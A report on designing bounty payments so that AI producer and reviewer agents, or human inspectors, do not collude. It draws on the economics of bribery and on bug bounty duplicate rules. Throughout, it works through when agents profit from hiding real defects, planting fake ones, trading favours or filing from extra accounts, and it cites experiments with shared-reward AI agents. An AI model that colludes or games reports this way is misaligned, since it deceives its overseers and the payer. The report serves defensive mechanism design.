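An accepted report earns the pair the bounty b and costs the producer its charge L, but it may also cause other losses. For example, the payer may cancel a bonus for work that passes on the first attempt, or the producer may have to redo part of the job. If S is the total of these other losses across both agents, an accepted report changes the pair's combined reward by b − L − S.

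Now suppose the reviewer has found a real defect. It has already spent the review cost, so that no longer matters. Silence leaves the combined reward unchanged, so hiding the defect pays when

b < L + S.

If the work is sound, the producer can spend k units on planting a defect for the reviewer to report. The pair then gains b − L − S − k, so planting pays when

b > L + S + k.

With L = 4, S = 6 and k = 1, hiding a defect is profitable at any bounty below 10 and planting one at any bounty above 11, so neither is profitable when the bounty is from 10 to 11.

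Suppose the producer bears all of S. At a bounty of 7, a report costs the producer 10 units and earns the reviewer 7. If the producer pays the reviewer 8.5 units not to report the defect, each is 1.5 units better off. At a bounty of 14, the producer can spend 11 units on a planted defect, and the reviewer can report it and give the producer 12.5 units of the bounty. Each again gains 1.5 units.

The original running example had no S, so its safe range was 4 to 5. Its bounty of 10 would earn a cooperating pair 5 units for every planted defect.

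Raising L or S moves both ends of the range up together without widening it. To widen it, the payer needs to penalize dishonesty itself. Suppose random review of unflagged work exposes one hidden defect in ten and the payer charges the pair 30 units for each one exposed, an average penalty of 3 units per hidden defect. Suppose tracing also exposes one planted defect in ten, at a charge of 20 units each, for an average penalty of 2. Hiding then pays only below 10 − 3 = 7, and planting only above 11 + 2 = 13, so the safe range is 7 to 13.

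The range also depends on assumptions that may not hold, as the next table shows.

| Assumption | Hiding pays below | Planting pays above |
|---|---|---|
| No later penalties | 10 | 11 |
| Average penalties of 3 for hiding and 2 for planting | 7 | 13 |
| Same penalties, but the planted defect saves 2 units of work | 7 | 10 |
| Same penalties, but the pair agrees in advance not to check | 11 | 13 |
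| No later penalties, but favours lose a fifth of their value | 8 | 13.75 |

Planting a defect can save the producer work, because leaving out a necessary step is often easier than doing it. The producer can then tell the reviewer which step is missing. With this saving, k is −2, and no bounty is safe without later penalties, because planting is profitable above 8 and hiding is profitable below 10.

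A reviewer that agrees not to check also saves the cost of reviewing. If one piece in four is defective and a check costs 1 unit, the reviewer spends an average of 4 units on checks per defect found. The bounty has to cover those 4 units too, which raises its lower limit from 7 to 11.

Collusion is harder when favours lose value in passing from the producer to the reviewer, which helps the payer. If the producer gives up 10 units and the reviewer receives only 8, the favour is too small to keep a reviewer from reporting when it would earn 9 by doing so.

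### Zero-sum rules, flat bounties and team rewards

Under a zero-sum rule, the bounty b equals L, so it is always too low to make planting defects profitable. It is also too low to prevent hiding defects whenever an accepted report makes the pair lose anything else. With b = L = 10 and S = 6, the pair gains 6 units by hiding a defect, or 3 after the average penalty. *RLAC* avoids this incentive to hide defects because its producer and reviewer have no other reward to lose, so an accepted report only moves one unit between them. Even then, a pair that pays for its own checking would save that expense by agreeing not to check.

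A payer that knows S can set the bounty at L + S, so that the pair neither gains nor loses from an accepted report once all of the pair's losses are counted. But S varies from one defect to the next, so a flat bounty is risky.

Suppose an accepted report of a minor defect costs the pair 5 units before the bounty, and a report of a serious one costs 30 because the producer has to redesign the work. With the same planting cost and penalties as before, the safe range is 2 to 8 for the minor defect and 27 to 33 for the serious one. A flat bounty of 10 is too high for the first and too low for the second, so the pair gains 2 units from each minor defect it plants and 17 from each serious defect it hides. The payer receives a steady supply of valid reports, all about minor defects.

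A single bounty can be safe for both kinds of defect only if their costs to the pair differ by no more than the width of the range, which is 6 units here. The payer could pay more for serious defects, but reviewers would then have a reason to exaggerate. The payer could also punish hidden serious defects more heavily. If the average penalty for hiding one rose from 3 units to 24, hiding it would be profitable only when the bounty was below 6 units, and any flat bounty from 6 to 8 units would be safe for both.

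Some payers may want to add bounties to a team's total reward and train every agent on that total. The producer and reviewer can then learn to plant defects or leave them unreported without exchanging messages, returning favours or trusting each other. Suppose the bounty is 14 and the producer makes four attempts, two of them sound and two with a planted defect that the reviewer reports. Each sound attempt scores 0 for the team and each planted one scores 3, so training makes planting more likely. If the bounty is 7, reporting a real defect lowers the total by 3, so training makes the reviewer less likely to report it.

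The same sum would give a single model with both roles a reason to collude with itself, as Wang and colleagues feared. A company that ran both agents and collected both rewards would also try to maximize that sum. A developer can avoid the problem in its own pipeline by training each agent only on its own reward, but an outside payer cannot stop a company from adding the two rewards together.

### What economists learned from bribed inspectors

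Becker and Stigler's 1974 article contained two remedies for bribery. One was to pay enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that a dishonest one had something to lose. Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, sets this out with an official who earns a wage w, could earn v in another job, and falls back to v if someone detects a bribe, which happens with probability p. If an undetected official keeps both the wage and a bribe B, honesty pays when

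p(w − v) > (1 − p)B.

If one bribe in four is detected and the bribe is 6 units, the official's job must pay at least 18 units more than the alternative to deter bribery.

The other remedy was closer to a defect bounty. Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, describe it as a system in which private enforcers investigate offences, prosecute offenders and keep the whole fine. An enforcer that loses its case pays the defendant's legal expenses. This is a zero-sum rule with a report charge. The enforcer will not accept less than the fine to stay silent, and the offender has no reason to offer more. Becker and Stigler thought it better to reward success than to punish misconduct, as quoted by Adamson and Rentschler in *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice*.

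Landes and Posner object that private enforcers would catch too many offenders. The cheapest way to deter an offence is often a high fine that the state rarely imposes, but a high fine also attracts private enforcers. In the inspection game, a larger charge led to less checking. Landes and Posner get the opposite result because their enforcers compete and the cost per offender rises with the share caught, so a larger fine pays for a more thorough search.

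Jean Tirole's 1986 model of collusion has three levels: an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor can conceal evidence about the worker but cannot forge it. To prevent collusion, the owner pays the supervisor at least as much for the evidence as the worker would pay to suppress it. That amount is the lower limit of a safe bounty. The model has no upper limit because nobody in it can manufacture evidence, but a bounty on code defects needs one because a producer can create real defects if the bounty is high enough.

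A bounty smaller than the producer's loss from a report may only increase the bribe. If the producer would lose 10 units from a report, raising the bounty from 5 to 8 still leaves room for a deal, and the reviewer asks for more. Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, model a factory and a pollution inspector and find that a higher penalty for corruption can increase pollution. One possible explanation is that the prospect of bribes gives the inspector an incentive to look for pollution, and the penalty weakens that incentive. Mookherjee and Png still conclude that bribery is an inefficient way to motivate inspectors and that society should eliminate it.

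The published work closest to the safe range is Polinsky and Shavell's *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (2001). In their model, inspectors can take bribes from offenders, frame innocent people to collect a reward, or extort money by threatening to frame them. All three weaken deterrence. In their numerical example, an offender has an 11% chance of detection and faces a $10,000 fine, so an offence costs $1,100 on average. If the inspector accepts a $7,000 bribe instead, the average cost falls to $770. But an innocent person also has a 3.3% chance of having to pay $7,000, or $231 on average. Committing the offence therefore adds only $539 to a person's expected payment, about half the original deterrent.

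A reward for inspectors who report offenders stops bribery if it is high enough, but encourages framing if it is too high. Suppose an offender's fine is 10 units, the state detects one bribe in five, and each party to a detected bribe pays 10. Bribery then stops once the reward reaches 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6. Suppose the state also detects three framings in ten, and in those cases takes back the reward and fines the inspector 10. Framing is then profitable once 0.7 times the reward exceeds the expected fine of 3, which happens at a reward of about 4.3, so no reward prevents both bribery and framing.

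Better detection of framing could open a gap between the two limits. But Polinsky and Shavell prove that a state that weighs costs against benefits will never pay for such a gap, because it could save money by detecting less until the gap closed. A payer that follows the same logic has no margin for error, so one that is unsure of S or k has a reason to buy more auditing than is optimal under this theory.

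Framing differs from planting by agreement because the accused person is a victim, not a partner. An AI reviewer could likewise demand money from a careful producer by threatening to file an invented report. The threat is credible only if the judge makes enough mistakes for invented reports to be profitable, so a report charge that deters them also removes the threat. Polinsky and Shavell advise against punishing the demand for money, because inspectors might then frame innocent people instead of taking their money, which is worse.

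### Keeping the reviewer's reward secret

*Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) describes a way to make bribery fail more often. The principal randomly chooses the inspector's pay and tells the inspector but not the person under inspection, who then doesn't know how large a bribe the inspector would accept and may offer too little.

In their model, an inspector who falsely approves an offence loses the whole wage if the principal finds out. For a producer and a reviewer, suppose carelessness saves the producer 2 units, a report costs it 10, and the payer detects one false approval in five. A reviewer paid 10 units loses 2 on average by accepting a bribe, so the producer must offer more than 2, which is more than it saved. A fixed wage of 10 therefore deters carelessness, while a fixed wage of 5 would leave the producer a profit of 1.

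Now the payer gives the reviewer 10 units one time in five and nothing otherwise, at an average cost of 2. The producer can choose between two sensible bribes:

- A tiny bribe succeeds with the four reviewers in five who have nothing to lose. The fifth reports the producer, so the average result is 2 − 0.2 × 10 = 0, before the bribe itself.
- A bribe just above 2 succeeds with every reviewer but costs as much as carelessness saved.

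Carelessness is unprofitable either way, and the payer has cut its wage bill by 80%. Ortner and Chassang's best scheme, which spreads the pay over many levels, would reduce average pay further, to about 1.1 units.

This protects the payer against deliberate carelessness, but a producer that has already made an honest mistake would pay up to 10 units to hide it. Keeping the bounty secret from the producer can still help. If the bounty is fixed at 9, the producer offers the reviewer slightly more than 9 and hides every defect. If the bounty is secretly 7 or 11 with equal chance, the producer does best to offer slightly more than 7, and the half of reviewers with a bounty of 11 refuse and report the defect. The average bounty is still 9, and no bounty exceeds 11, the point at which planting defects becomes profitable. A known bounty between 10 and 11 would work even better, but the payer may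 not know these limits.

The reviewer has to know its own bounty before it decides, otherwise only the average bounty will affect its behaviour. The producer must not be able to see the bounty, so the two agents must not share instructions or logs that reveal it. A reviewer could tell the producer that its bounty is high, but a reviewer with a low bounty would gain from making the same claim, so the producer has little reason to believe it.

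Random pay can also backfire. Inspectors may already differ in how much they dislike taking bribes, in ways the briber can't see. Ortner and Chassang show that random pay helps if most inspectors have weak scruples and progressively fewer have stronger ones, but that fixed pay is better if strong scruples are more common. They also suggest varying how closely the principal watches each inspector instead of pay, because honest inspectors would find uneven monitoring less unfair.

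The total number of reports is not enough to tell whether such a change worked, because it may fall when producers become more careful or when reviewers become easier to bribe. Ortner and Chassang propose comparing reviewers on different pay while producers' behaviour stays the same. Suppose reviewers paid 0, 5 and 10 units report defects in 2%, 6% and 16% of pieces. Moving some of the middle group to the two extremes in equal numbers would leave the budget unchanged, and those reviewers would report defects in an average of 9% of pieces instead of 6%. In Ortner and Chassang's model, a small change in the direction that produces more reports reduces offences.

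In a New York City operation called Ampscam, police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A payer could similarly mix in reviewers that accept a producer's offer to share the proceeds and then report it, so that the producer risks exposure with every offer.

### Self-challenges and destroyed deposits

Some blockchain systems let anyone post the result of a computation together with a deposit. Other participants then have a fixed time to challenge it. If a challenge succeeds, the poster loses the deposit and the challenger receives a reward from it.

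If the challenger received the whole deposit, a cheater that saw an honest challenger about to expose it could challenge itself first from a second account and recover its money. Failed cheating would then cost almost nothing. Some systems therefore destroy part of the deposit. If the deposit is 10 units and the challenger receives 6, a cheater that challenges itself still loses 4.

The cheater and an honest challenger can also save those 4 units by cooperating. A challenge costs the cheater 10 and earns the challenger 6, so both gain if the cheater pays the challenger 8 to stay silent. In terms of the safe range, L is 10 and b is 6, which deters planting but encourages hiding. Destroying more of the deposit raises the cost of a self-challenge and the value of silence by the same amount.

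Open systems can tolerate this better than a pipeline with one appointed reviewer, because the cheater would have to bribe everyone who might notice. But a pipeline has less need to destroy deposits, because the payer decides which agents may file reports and can stop a producer from reviewing its own work under another name.

### Why colluders need to trust each other

All these calculations assume that the two agents keep their promises, but in a single encounter they have good reason to break them. Suppose the bounty is 7 units and the producer gives the reviewer 8.5 to stay silent. The reviewer can keep the 8.5 and report the defect anyway, for a total of 15.5. If the producer instead promises to pay afterwards, it can refuse once the reviewer has approved the work. Planting has the same weakness, since the reviewer can keep the whole bounty instead of sharing it and leave the producer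 with the charge.

Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, study this problem among strangers who collude in peer review. Large computer science conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they want to review. On public social platforms, authors offer to bid on each other's papers and give them high scores. Xing and Brian reproduce three recruitment threads, but they estimate how well the arrangement works using a model and a simulation, because conferences do not release their bidding data.

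In the model, two strangers find each other, exchange paper numbers, place their bids and then write their reviews. At the review stage, each author does better to review honestly, because inflating the partner's score takes effort, risks punishment and cannot improve the review that the partner is writing separately. Each can predict that the other will review honestly, so neither has a reason to bid, reveal a paper number or answer the recruitment post. A more valuable publication does not change the result, because each author's benefit depends entirely on the other's choice.

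Since the posts exist, something must enforce the promises. Xing and Brian point out that authors always see their own reviews, that major conferences have deadlines every two or three months, and that the recruitment groups remember who returned favours. If one betrayal ends the partnership, keeping the promise pays when the chance of another round is at least

(expected punishment + effort) / benefit + bidding cost / (chance of assignment × benefit).

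This example values future rewards the same as present ones. Suppose an inflated review is worth 10 units to the author who receives it, takes 3 units of effort to write and carries an expected punishment of 1 unit. If each bid reduces the reviewer's payoff by 0.5 units and wins the assignment half the time, the partners need at least a 50% chance of another round to sustain collusion. If a language model writes the review and the effort falls to zero, 20% is enough. In a simulation with 20,000 agents, the share that could sustain collusion rose from 68% when the effort equaled 40% of the benefit to 92% when it equaled 8%.

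The same reasoning applies to a reviewer that hides defects for 8.5 units when the bounty is 7. Betraying the producer earns it 7 extra units once, while staying loyal earns it 1.5 extra units in each later deal. To stay loyal, it must expect nearly five more deals, which means an 82% chance each time that the arrangement continues. The safe range is calculated for a pair with complete trust, so a bounty somewhat below it may still work against agents that rarely meet.

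Rotating reviewers makes repeat deals between the same partners less likely. Ortner and Chassang report that Ohio's environmental agency introduced staff rotation in 2014, although the reasons they give are more consistent standards and wider experience for inspectors. Rotation probably helps less when every reviewer is a copy of one model, because the copies share the same weights. If training has taught one copy to return favours, the others will tend to do so too.

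A payer can also make it harder for partners to check on each other. Xing and Brian found that random assignment does this by limiting the chance that any particular reviewer gets any particular paper. An author whose partner doesn't receive the paper can't tell whether the partner failed to bid or was unlucky. In the simulation, random assignment cut the success rate of the strongest bidding strategy from 67% to 31%. Before the change, partners had to tolerate three misses in a row to keep the risk of dropping a loyal partner below 10%, and could tolerate up to five before cheating became worthwhile. Afterwards they had to tolerate seven, but the upper limit was still five, so no workable rule remained. Honest reviewers' assignments kept about 97% of their original match with the papers' subjects.

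Random review of unflagged work can provide similar cover in a bounty scheme, provided the payer keeps the source of each report private. If a defect that the reviewer agreed to hide is discovered, the producer cannot tell whether the reviewer reported it or the judge happened to draw that piece of work. A reviewer could then accept the producer's favour, report the defect anyway and blame the random check.

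The protection has limits. In the simulation, none of the four types of detector that Xing and Brian tried had an F1 score above 0.322 against any bidding strategy. Collusion between two people raised an author's chance of acceptance from 25.0% to 28.2% but hardly changed the average quality of accepted papers. A payer that watches only average quality could therefore miss collusion that affects a few pieces.

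### What AI agents have and have not done

The experiments with AI agents give more evidence of silence under shared rewards than of bargaining. The unchecked approvals that Luo and colleagues saw resemble an agreement to stay silent, but the shared reward produced them without any promise or payment. Abbasloo and Cheng reported the closest case to planting defects, but it involved a single model and so no agreement either.

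Agarwal and colleagues, *RLAC* and Code-A1 gave their producers and reviewers no way to pay each other or to return a favour in a later task, so their results are weak evidence about whether trained agents would learn to bribe. To test that, an experiment would need to pair the same agents repeatedly, sometimes swap their roles, and set bounties both below and above the safe range. If the calculation is right, bounties below the range should lead to more hidden defects and bounties above it to more planted ones, and both effects should weaken when the payer changes the pairs after every task.

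## Several reviewers and one defect

So far, this report has assumed that one reviewer checks each piece of work. A payer may want several, because a second reviewer can catch what the first missed. An open bug bounty can also have several, because anyone can take part. Two reviewers may then report the same defect. The payer can pay only the first to report it, pay each of them in full, or divide among them a total that shrinks with each additional report.

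The payment rule determines how many reviewers find it worthwhile to check. In the running example, three pieces in ten are defective, the bounty is 10 units and a check costs 1. Suppose every check of a defective piece finds the defect. If the payer pays only the first report and all reviewers are equally fast, a lone reviewer makes an average profit of 2 units per piece, two make 0.5 each, and three break even. If the payer pays every report in full, each reviewer makes an average of 2 units however many there are. Ten reviewers would all check, and the payer would spend 100 units on a defect that any one of them would have found. If the total payment instead shrinks with each extra report, say to 9 units for two and 8.1 for three, and is divided equally, two reviewers make an average of 0.35 units each, while three would lose an average of 0.19 each.

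Paying only the first report also makes reviewers race to file. A reviewer that spends an extra hour confirming a suspicion can lose the whole bounty to one that filed a guess. Cantina's *Does it matter who submitted the finding first?* explains that only the first valid report is paid in the company's bounties, while order doesn't matter in its contests, where Cantina encourages contestants to submit once a report is ready. Firefox's bounty used to pay only the first reporter, which frustrated researchers who found a bug hours after someone else. Mozilla's *Firefox’s Bug Bounty in 2019 and into the Future* (2020) announced that the bounty would instead be split among everyone who reported the bug within 72 hours. The window is now 48 hours, and Mozilla pays extra for the better report.

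The next table shows what a reviewer earns before and after trying to exploit each rule.

| What the reviewer does | Pay only the first | Pay everyone in full | Divide a shrinking sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole finder files again from a second account | 10 → 10 | 10 → 20 | 10 → 9 |
| Finder with one equally fast rival does the same | 5 → 5 on average | 10 → 20 | 4.5 → 5.4 |
| Late finder passes off a duplicate as a new defect | 0 → 10 | 10 → 10 | 4.5 → 10 |
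| Sole finder passes off one defect as two | 10 → 20 | 10 → 20 | 10 → 20 |

Paying every duplicate report in full also rewards reviewers for sharing findings, because a friend who files the same report has the same effect as a second account. If the total payment shrinks with each duplicate, two reviewers who found the same defect earn 10 units together by filing one joint report, instead of 9 by filing separately.

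### One defect reported as several

No payment rule in the table stops a reviewer from splitting one defect into two reports. Whether the reviewer is paid twice depends on how the judge counts defects. In guidance for the bounty platform Intigriti, Anderson suggests asking whether the repair for the first report would also have fixed the second. If so, the two reports count as one defect.

The test also protects reviewers. Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* gives the example of ten places in an application where an attacker can inject database commands. Each usually needs its own repair, so a payer that rewards one report and rejects the other nine as duplicates gets nine findings free. A reviewer that expects this could report one flaw, wait for the repair and then report the next. The producer should not apply the test, because in the running example it would save 36 units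 by counting ten defects as one.

A reviewer can also describe a different attack that uses the same flaw. Code4rena's *Awarding* counts such reports as duplicates, and lets the judge reduce credit to 25%, 50% or 75% for a report that misses the flaw's most serious consequence.

### Code4rena's shrinking sum

Code4rena runs contests in which people search smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money, for flaws. Each finding earns shares in a fixed prize pot. The contest's designers wanted to reward unique findings and to resist Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as several. Under the original rule, if n people reported the same high-risk flaw, each received

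10 × 0.9^(n−1) / n

shares. Old awards in Code4rena's *Historical info* match this, with 2.7 shares each for three finders. Code4rena has since replaced 0.9 with 0.85, but CodeHawks' *Payouts* still lists 0.9, and Cantina's *Prize-pot Distribution* gives the same 4.5 and 2.7 points for two and three finders.

A pseudonymous auditor, Drastic Watermelon (2025), showed in *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math* that the original rule fails when someone else has also found the flaw. A sole finder who uses two accounts earns 2 × 4.5 = 9 shares instead of 10, but a finder with one rival who does the same earns 2 × 2.7 = 5.4 instead of 4.5.

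The second account shrinks the total by a tenth but increases the cheater's share of it. A sole finder already receives the whole total, so a second account only loses them money. With one rival, the total falls from 9 to 8.1, but the cheater's share rises from a half to two thirds. The cheater's payout therefore rises from 4.5 to 5.4, while the rival's falls from 4.5 to 2.7. HackenProof, which uses the 0.9 formula, tells researchers that multiple accounts bring no extra money, but this is true only of flaws that nobody else reports.

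If both finders use two accounts, each gets only 3.6 shares. But neither gains by stopping alone, because a finder who went back to one account while the other kept two would get 2.7. The fixed pot makes cheating slightly more attractive, because when the total shares for one flaw fall, each remaining share is worth more.

A cheater can't easily tell whether a rival has found the same flaw. Under the 0.9 rule, a second account loses 1 share if there is no rival and gains 0.9 if there is one, so it pays only when the chance of a rival is above 53%. With 0.85, the loss is 1.5 and the gain about 0.57, which raises the threshold to 73%. Code4rena also gives a 30% bonus to the report it selects for publication. If every report of a flaw is equally likely to be selected, the bonus raises the threshold further, to about 89%, because a sole finder who adds a second account loses part of a bonus they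 were sure to get.

Judging during the contest can let contestants learn how many others have reported a flaw before they decide whether to file duplicates. Drastic Watermelon describes a contestant who files once, learns from the judge that two others have reported the same flaw, and then files twice more under other accounts. Under the 0.9 rule, this raises the contestant's score from 2.7 to 3.9. Identity checks are a bigger obstacle than the formula, because extra passports are harder to get than extra email addresses.

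### Truebit's jackpot

Truebit, a system for outsourcing long computations from a blockchain, shrinks the reward much faster. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) wanted to pay people to check results that would nearly always be right. Truebit plants errors because an ordinary bounty would rarely pay out.

The producer, called the solver, prepares a right and a wrong answer and commits to both before it learns which to show. In about one task in a thousand, selected at random, it must show the wrong one. Anyone who has posted a deposit can check the answer, and those who challenge a planted error win a jackpot. Afterwards the solver reveals the right answer, so the customer still gets it. A checker that challenges a correct answer loses its deposit. With errors this rare, a check that costs 1 unit is worthwhile only if the jackpot averages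 more than 1,000 units.

The white paper states the jackpot rule in two ways. With J for the full jackpot and k for the number of challenges, the description of the protocol pays each challenger J/2^(k−1). The security analysis instead limits the total for all challengers to J/2^(k−1). The difference matters for a checker with two accounts. Suppose J is 10:

- If each challenger receives J/2^(k−1), a sole finder earns 10 from one account and 5 + 5 from two. With one rival, it earns 5 from one account and 2.5 + 2.5 from two. The second account gains nothing but halves the rival's reward.
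- If the challengers share J/2^(k−1), a sole finder drops from 10 to 5. With one rival, it drops from 2.5 to about 1.7.

Only the version that limits the total makes a second account a loss in both cases. Halving the total is also the smallest cut that removes the gain from a second account against any number of rivals. When many others have found the same error, a second account almost doubles the cheater's share of the total, so the total has to fall by at least half to cancel the gain.

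The table compares the rules, leaving out bonuses. It includes AgentArena, a contest for AI agents that review smart contracts. According to AgentArena's *Reward Distribution*, a high-severity flaw is worth 16 points, minus 1 for each duplicate, and the agents that found it share the points equally. The last column assumes at most one rival.

| Rule | Sole finder, one account → two | One rival, one account → two | Chance of a rival needed |
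|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split of a fixed 10 | 10 → 10 | 5 → 6.7 | Any |
| AgentArena | 16 → 15 | 7.5 → 9.3 | 35% |
| Code4rena, original (0.9) | 10 → 9 | 4.5 → 5.4 | 53% |
| Code4rena, current (0.85) | 10 → 8.5 | 4.25 → 4.8 | 73% |
| Truebit, same sum for each challenger | 10 → 10 | 5 → 5 | Never pays |
| Truebit, limit on the total | 10 → 5 | 2.5 → 1.7 | Never pays |

The protection also reduces what honest checkers earn. If five of them find the same error, each gets about 0.13 units under the limit on the total, compared with 1.3 under Code4rena's original rule. The solver can also claim a share for an error it planted, so even a lone checker should expect to split the reward.

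A jackpot that shrinks quickly also makes sabotage possible. Teutsch and Reitwießner describe an attacker who waits for a planted error and challenges it a hundred times, which reduces everyone's jackpot to almost nothing. Honest checkers may then leave, and the attacker can submit a false result unopposed. They propose that checkers choose tasks at random, so the attacker cannot predict which ones they will skip. If each task draws five honest checkers on average, the chance that at least one examines it is more than 99%.

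Truebit also hides challenges from copycats. Each checker posts a scrambled number, and others can't tell from it whether the checker is challenging until the deadline has passed. A later proposal, *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018), drops planted errors and jackpots. It requires solvers to submit cryptographic evidence, tied to a secret, that they ran the computation independently.

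### The HackerOne employee who resubmitted reports

Someone who can read other people's reports can file duplicates without finding any defects. In 2022, a HackerOne employee whose job was to assess reports copied them and approached customers outside the platform to claim further bounties. The Hacker News' *HackerOne Bug Bounty* (2022) dates the employee's access from 4 April to 23 June.

Honest duplicates are common on bug bounty platforms, which made the copies less conspicuous. On 22 June, a customer questioned a report that resembled an earlier one and came with intimidating messages. HackerOne found from its logs that only one employee had opened every report the customer found suspicious, according to SecureWorld (2022). It cut off the employee's access within a day and later dismissed them. The Stack (2022) reported that HackerOne contacted seven customers whom the employee was known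 or suspected to have approached.

Paying only for the first report prevented at least one payment for a duplicate. The software company Sage told The Stack that a person using the same online name had reported a flaw in May. Sage sent the person to HackerOne's platform and paid nothing, because another researcher had already reported the flaw. Dark Reading's *HackerOne Employee Fired for Stealing and Selling Bug Reports for Personal Gain* reports that HackerOne treated all the employee's submissions as duplicates and said they did not affect the original finders' bounties. If the reward had shrunk with each additional report of a flaw, every undetected copy would also have reduced the original finder's reward.

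An insider could exploit the first-report rule by filing before the real finder or changing the order of reports. Researchers had long suspected platform staff of stealing reports and marking the originals as duplicates, but according to Risky Biz News, nobody had posted evidence. A payer with several AI reviewers can reduce the risk by hiding each reviewer's report from the others until all have filed.

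### Copies of one model

AI reviewers make duplicates more likely. In May 2026, Linux creator Linus Torvalds complained of "enormous duplication" on the kernel's security mailing list, caused by people finding the same flaws with the same tools. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes him as warning that when someone finds a bug with AI, someone else has probably found it already.

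Copies also tend to miss the same defects. Sprague (2026), in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, argues that everyone who uses the same models has the same blind spots. Sprague runs HackerOne, which depends on human researchers, but the arithmetic supports the concern. Three reviewers who each find 60% of defects independently will together find about 94%, while three copies that always find the same defects will together find only 60%.

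Reducing the total reward as more reviewers report the same defect encourages them to look for different ones, since a unique finding earns 10 units and one that three reviewers share earns each of them 2.7 or less. But the reduction deters false identities less when duplicates are predictable. A person who knows that rivals use the same model can be fairly sure they will report whatever it finds on a first pass. The chance that a rival reports such a defect may then exceed even Code4rena's threshold of 73%, above which filing from a second account raises the person's expected payout. The person can therefore file the obvious defects from several accounts and the unusual ones from only one.

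Extra accounts take almost no effort to run when software does the reviewing. AgentArena's *Introduction* says that registered agents automatically join every new task, so a builder who could register a second copy of an agent under another name would need to do little else. The payer has to control who takes part or make each report cost money. Ng (2026) reported in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* that HackerOne began requiring identity checks in the third quarter of 2026. Firedancer, which develops software for the Solana blockchain, requires researchers to destroy one unit of Solana's currency for each report they want considered for a bounty, even if the report turns out to be a duplicate.

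Under Code4rena's original rule, charging 1 unit per report would make extra accounts unprofitable, because each adds less than 1 unit on average. It would also charge honest reviewers for duplicates they could not have foreseen. A tool from the bounty platform Immunefi can warn researchers of a duplicate before they file. This saves honest researchers effort, but if the total payout shrinks with each duplicate, a cheater could use the same warning to learn that a rival exists.

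A payer that runs its own reviewers can count all copies of a model as one reporter instead of charging them. Code4rena's *Judging criteria* treats several reports of one flaw from the same person or team as a single submission. An open contest can do this only if its organizers know which accounts belong to the same person or team.

Code4rena once had another way to avoid paying repeatedly for what automated tools could find. It reserved the first hour of each contest for a race between bots, shared the winning report with everyone, and excluded the issues found by the best tools from the rest of the contest. A payer could similarly run one copy of a model first, pay for its findings once, and pay later reviewers only for defects it missed.
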